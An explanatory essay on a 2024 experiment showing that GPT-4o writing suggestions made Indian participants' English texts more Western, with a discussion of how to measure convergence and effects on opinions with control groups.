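A suggestion tool can change people's writing even when no one has deliberately biased it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each country received suggested completions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without them.

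With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They chose Western subjects more often and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The tool also saved the Americans more effort than it saved the Indians. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the process with a cartoon in which a writer is about to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan, sees the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone", and accepts it because the writer thinks Stallone is great too.

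The experiment compares finished texts, including the words people accepted, so it can't separate copying from influence. This limitation matters less for writing style than for opinions. If the concern is that Indian writing in English is losing its character, the loss is the same whether people accepted suggested words or absorbed the style. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Better suggestions would address both copying and influence, while making people more selective about what they accept would address only copying.

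No rate per suggestion can capture this change. "Sylvester Stallone" is a perfectly good answer, and the tool does no visible harm to the one person who accepts it. The effect appears only when researchers compare groups:

convergence = difference between the two countries' texts without the tool − difference with the tool

Greater similarity between Indians' and Americans' assisted texts doesn't show which group's writing changed. Americans could have started writing more like Indians, or both could have adopted the model's own bland style. Researchers have to compare each country's assisted texts with both countries' unassisted ones to tell, so the experiment needed a control group in each country. Only 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without assistance, so the experiment gives a better idea of the direction of the change than of its size.

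For opinions, the corresponding measure is the change in views among people who had the tool minus the change among people who did not:

effect on views = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

The first term should include everyone assigned to the tool, even those who accepted nothing. Leaving them out would break the random assignment and assume that rejected suggestions have no effect, which the experiment is meant to test.
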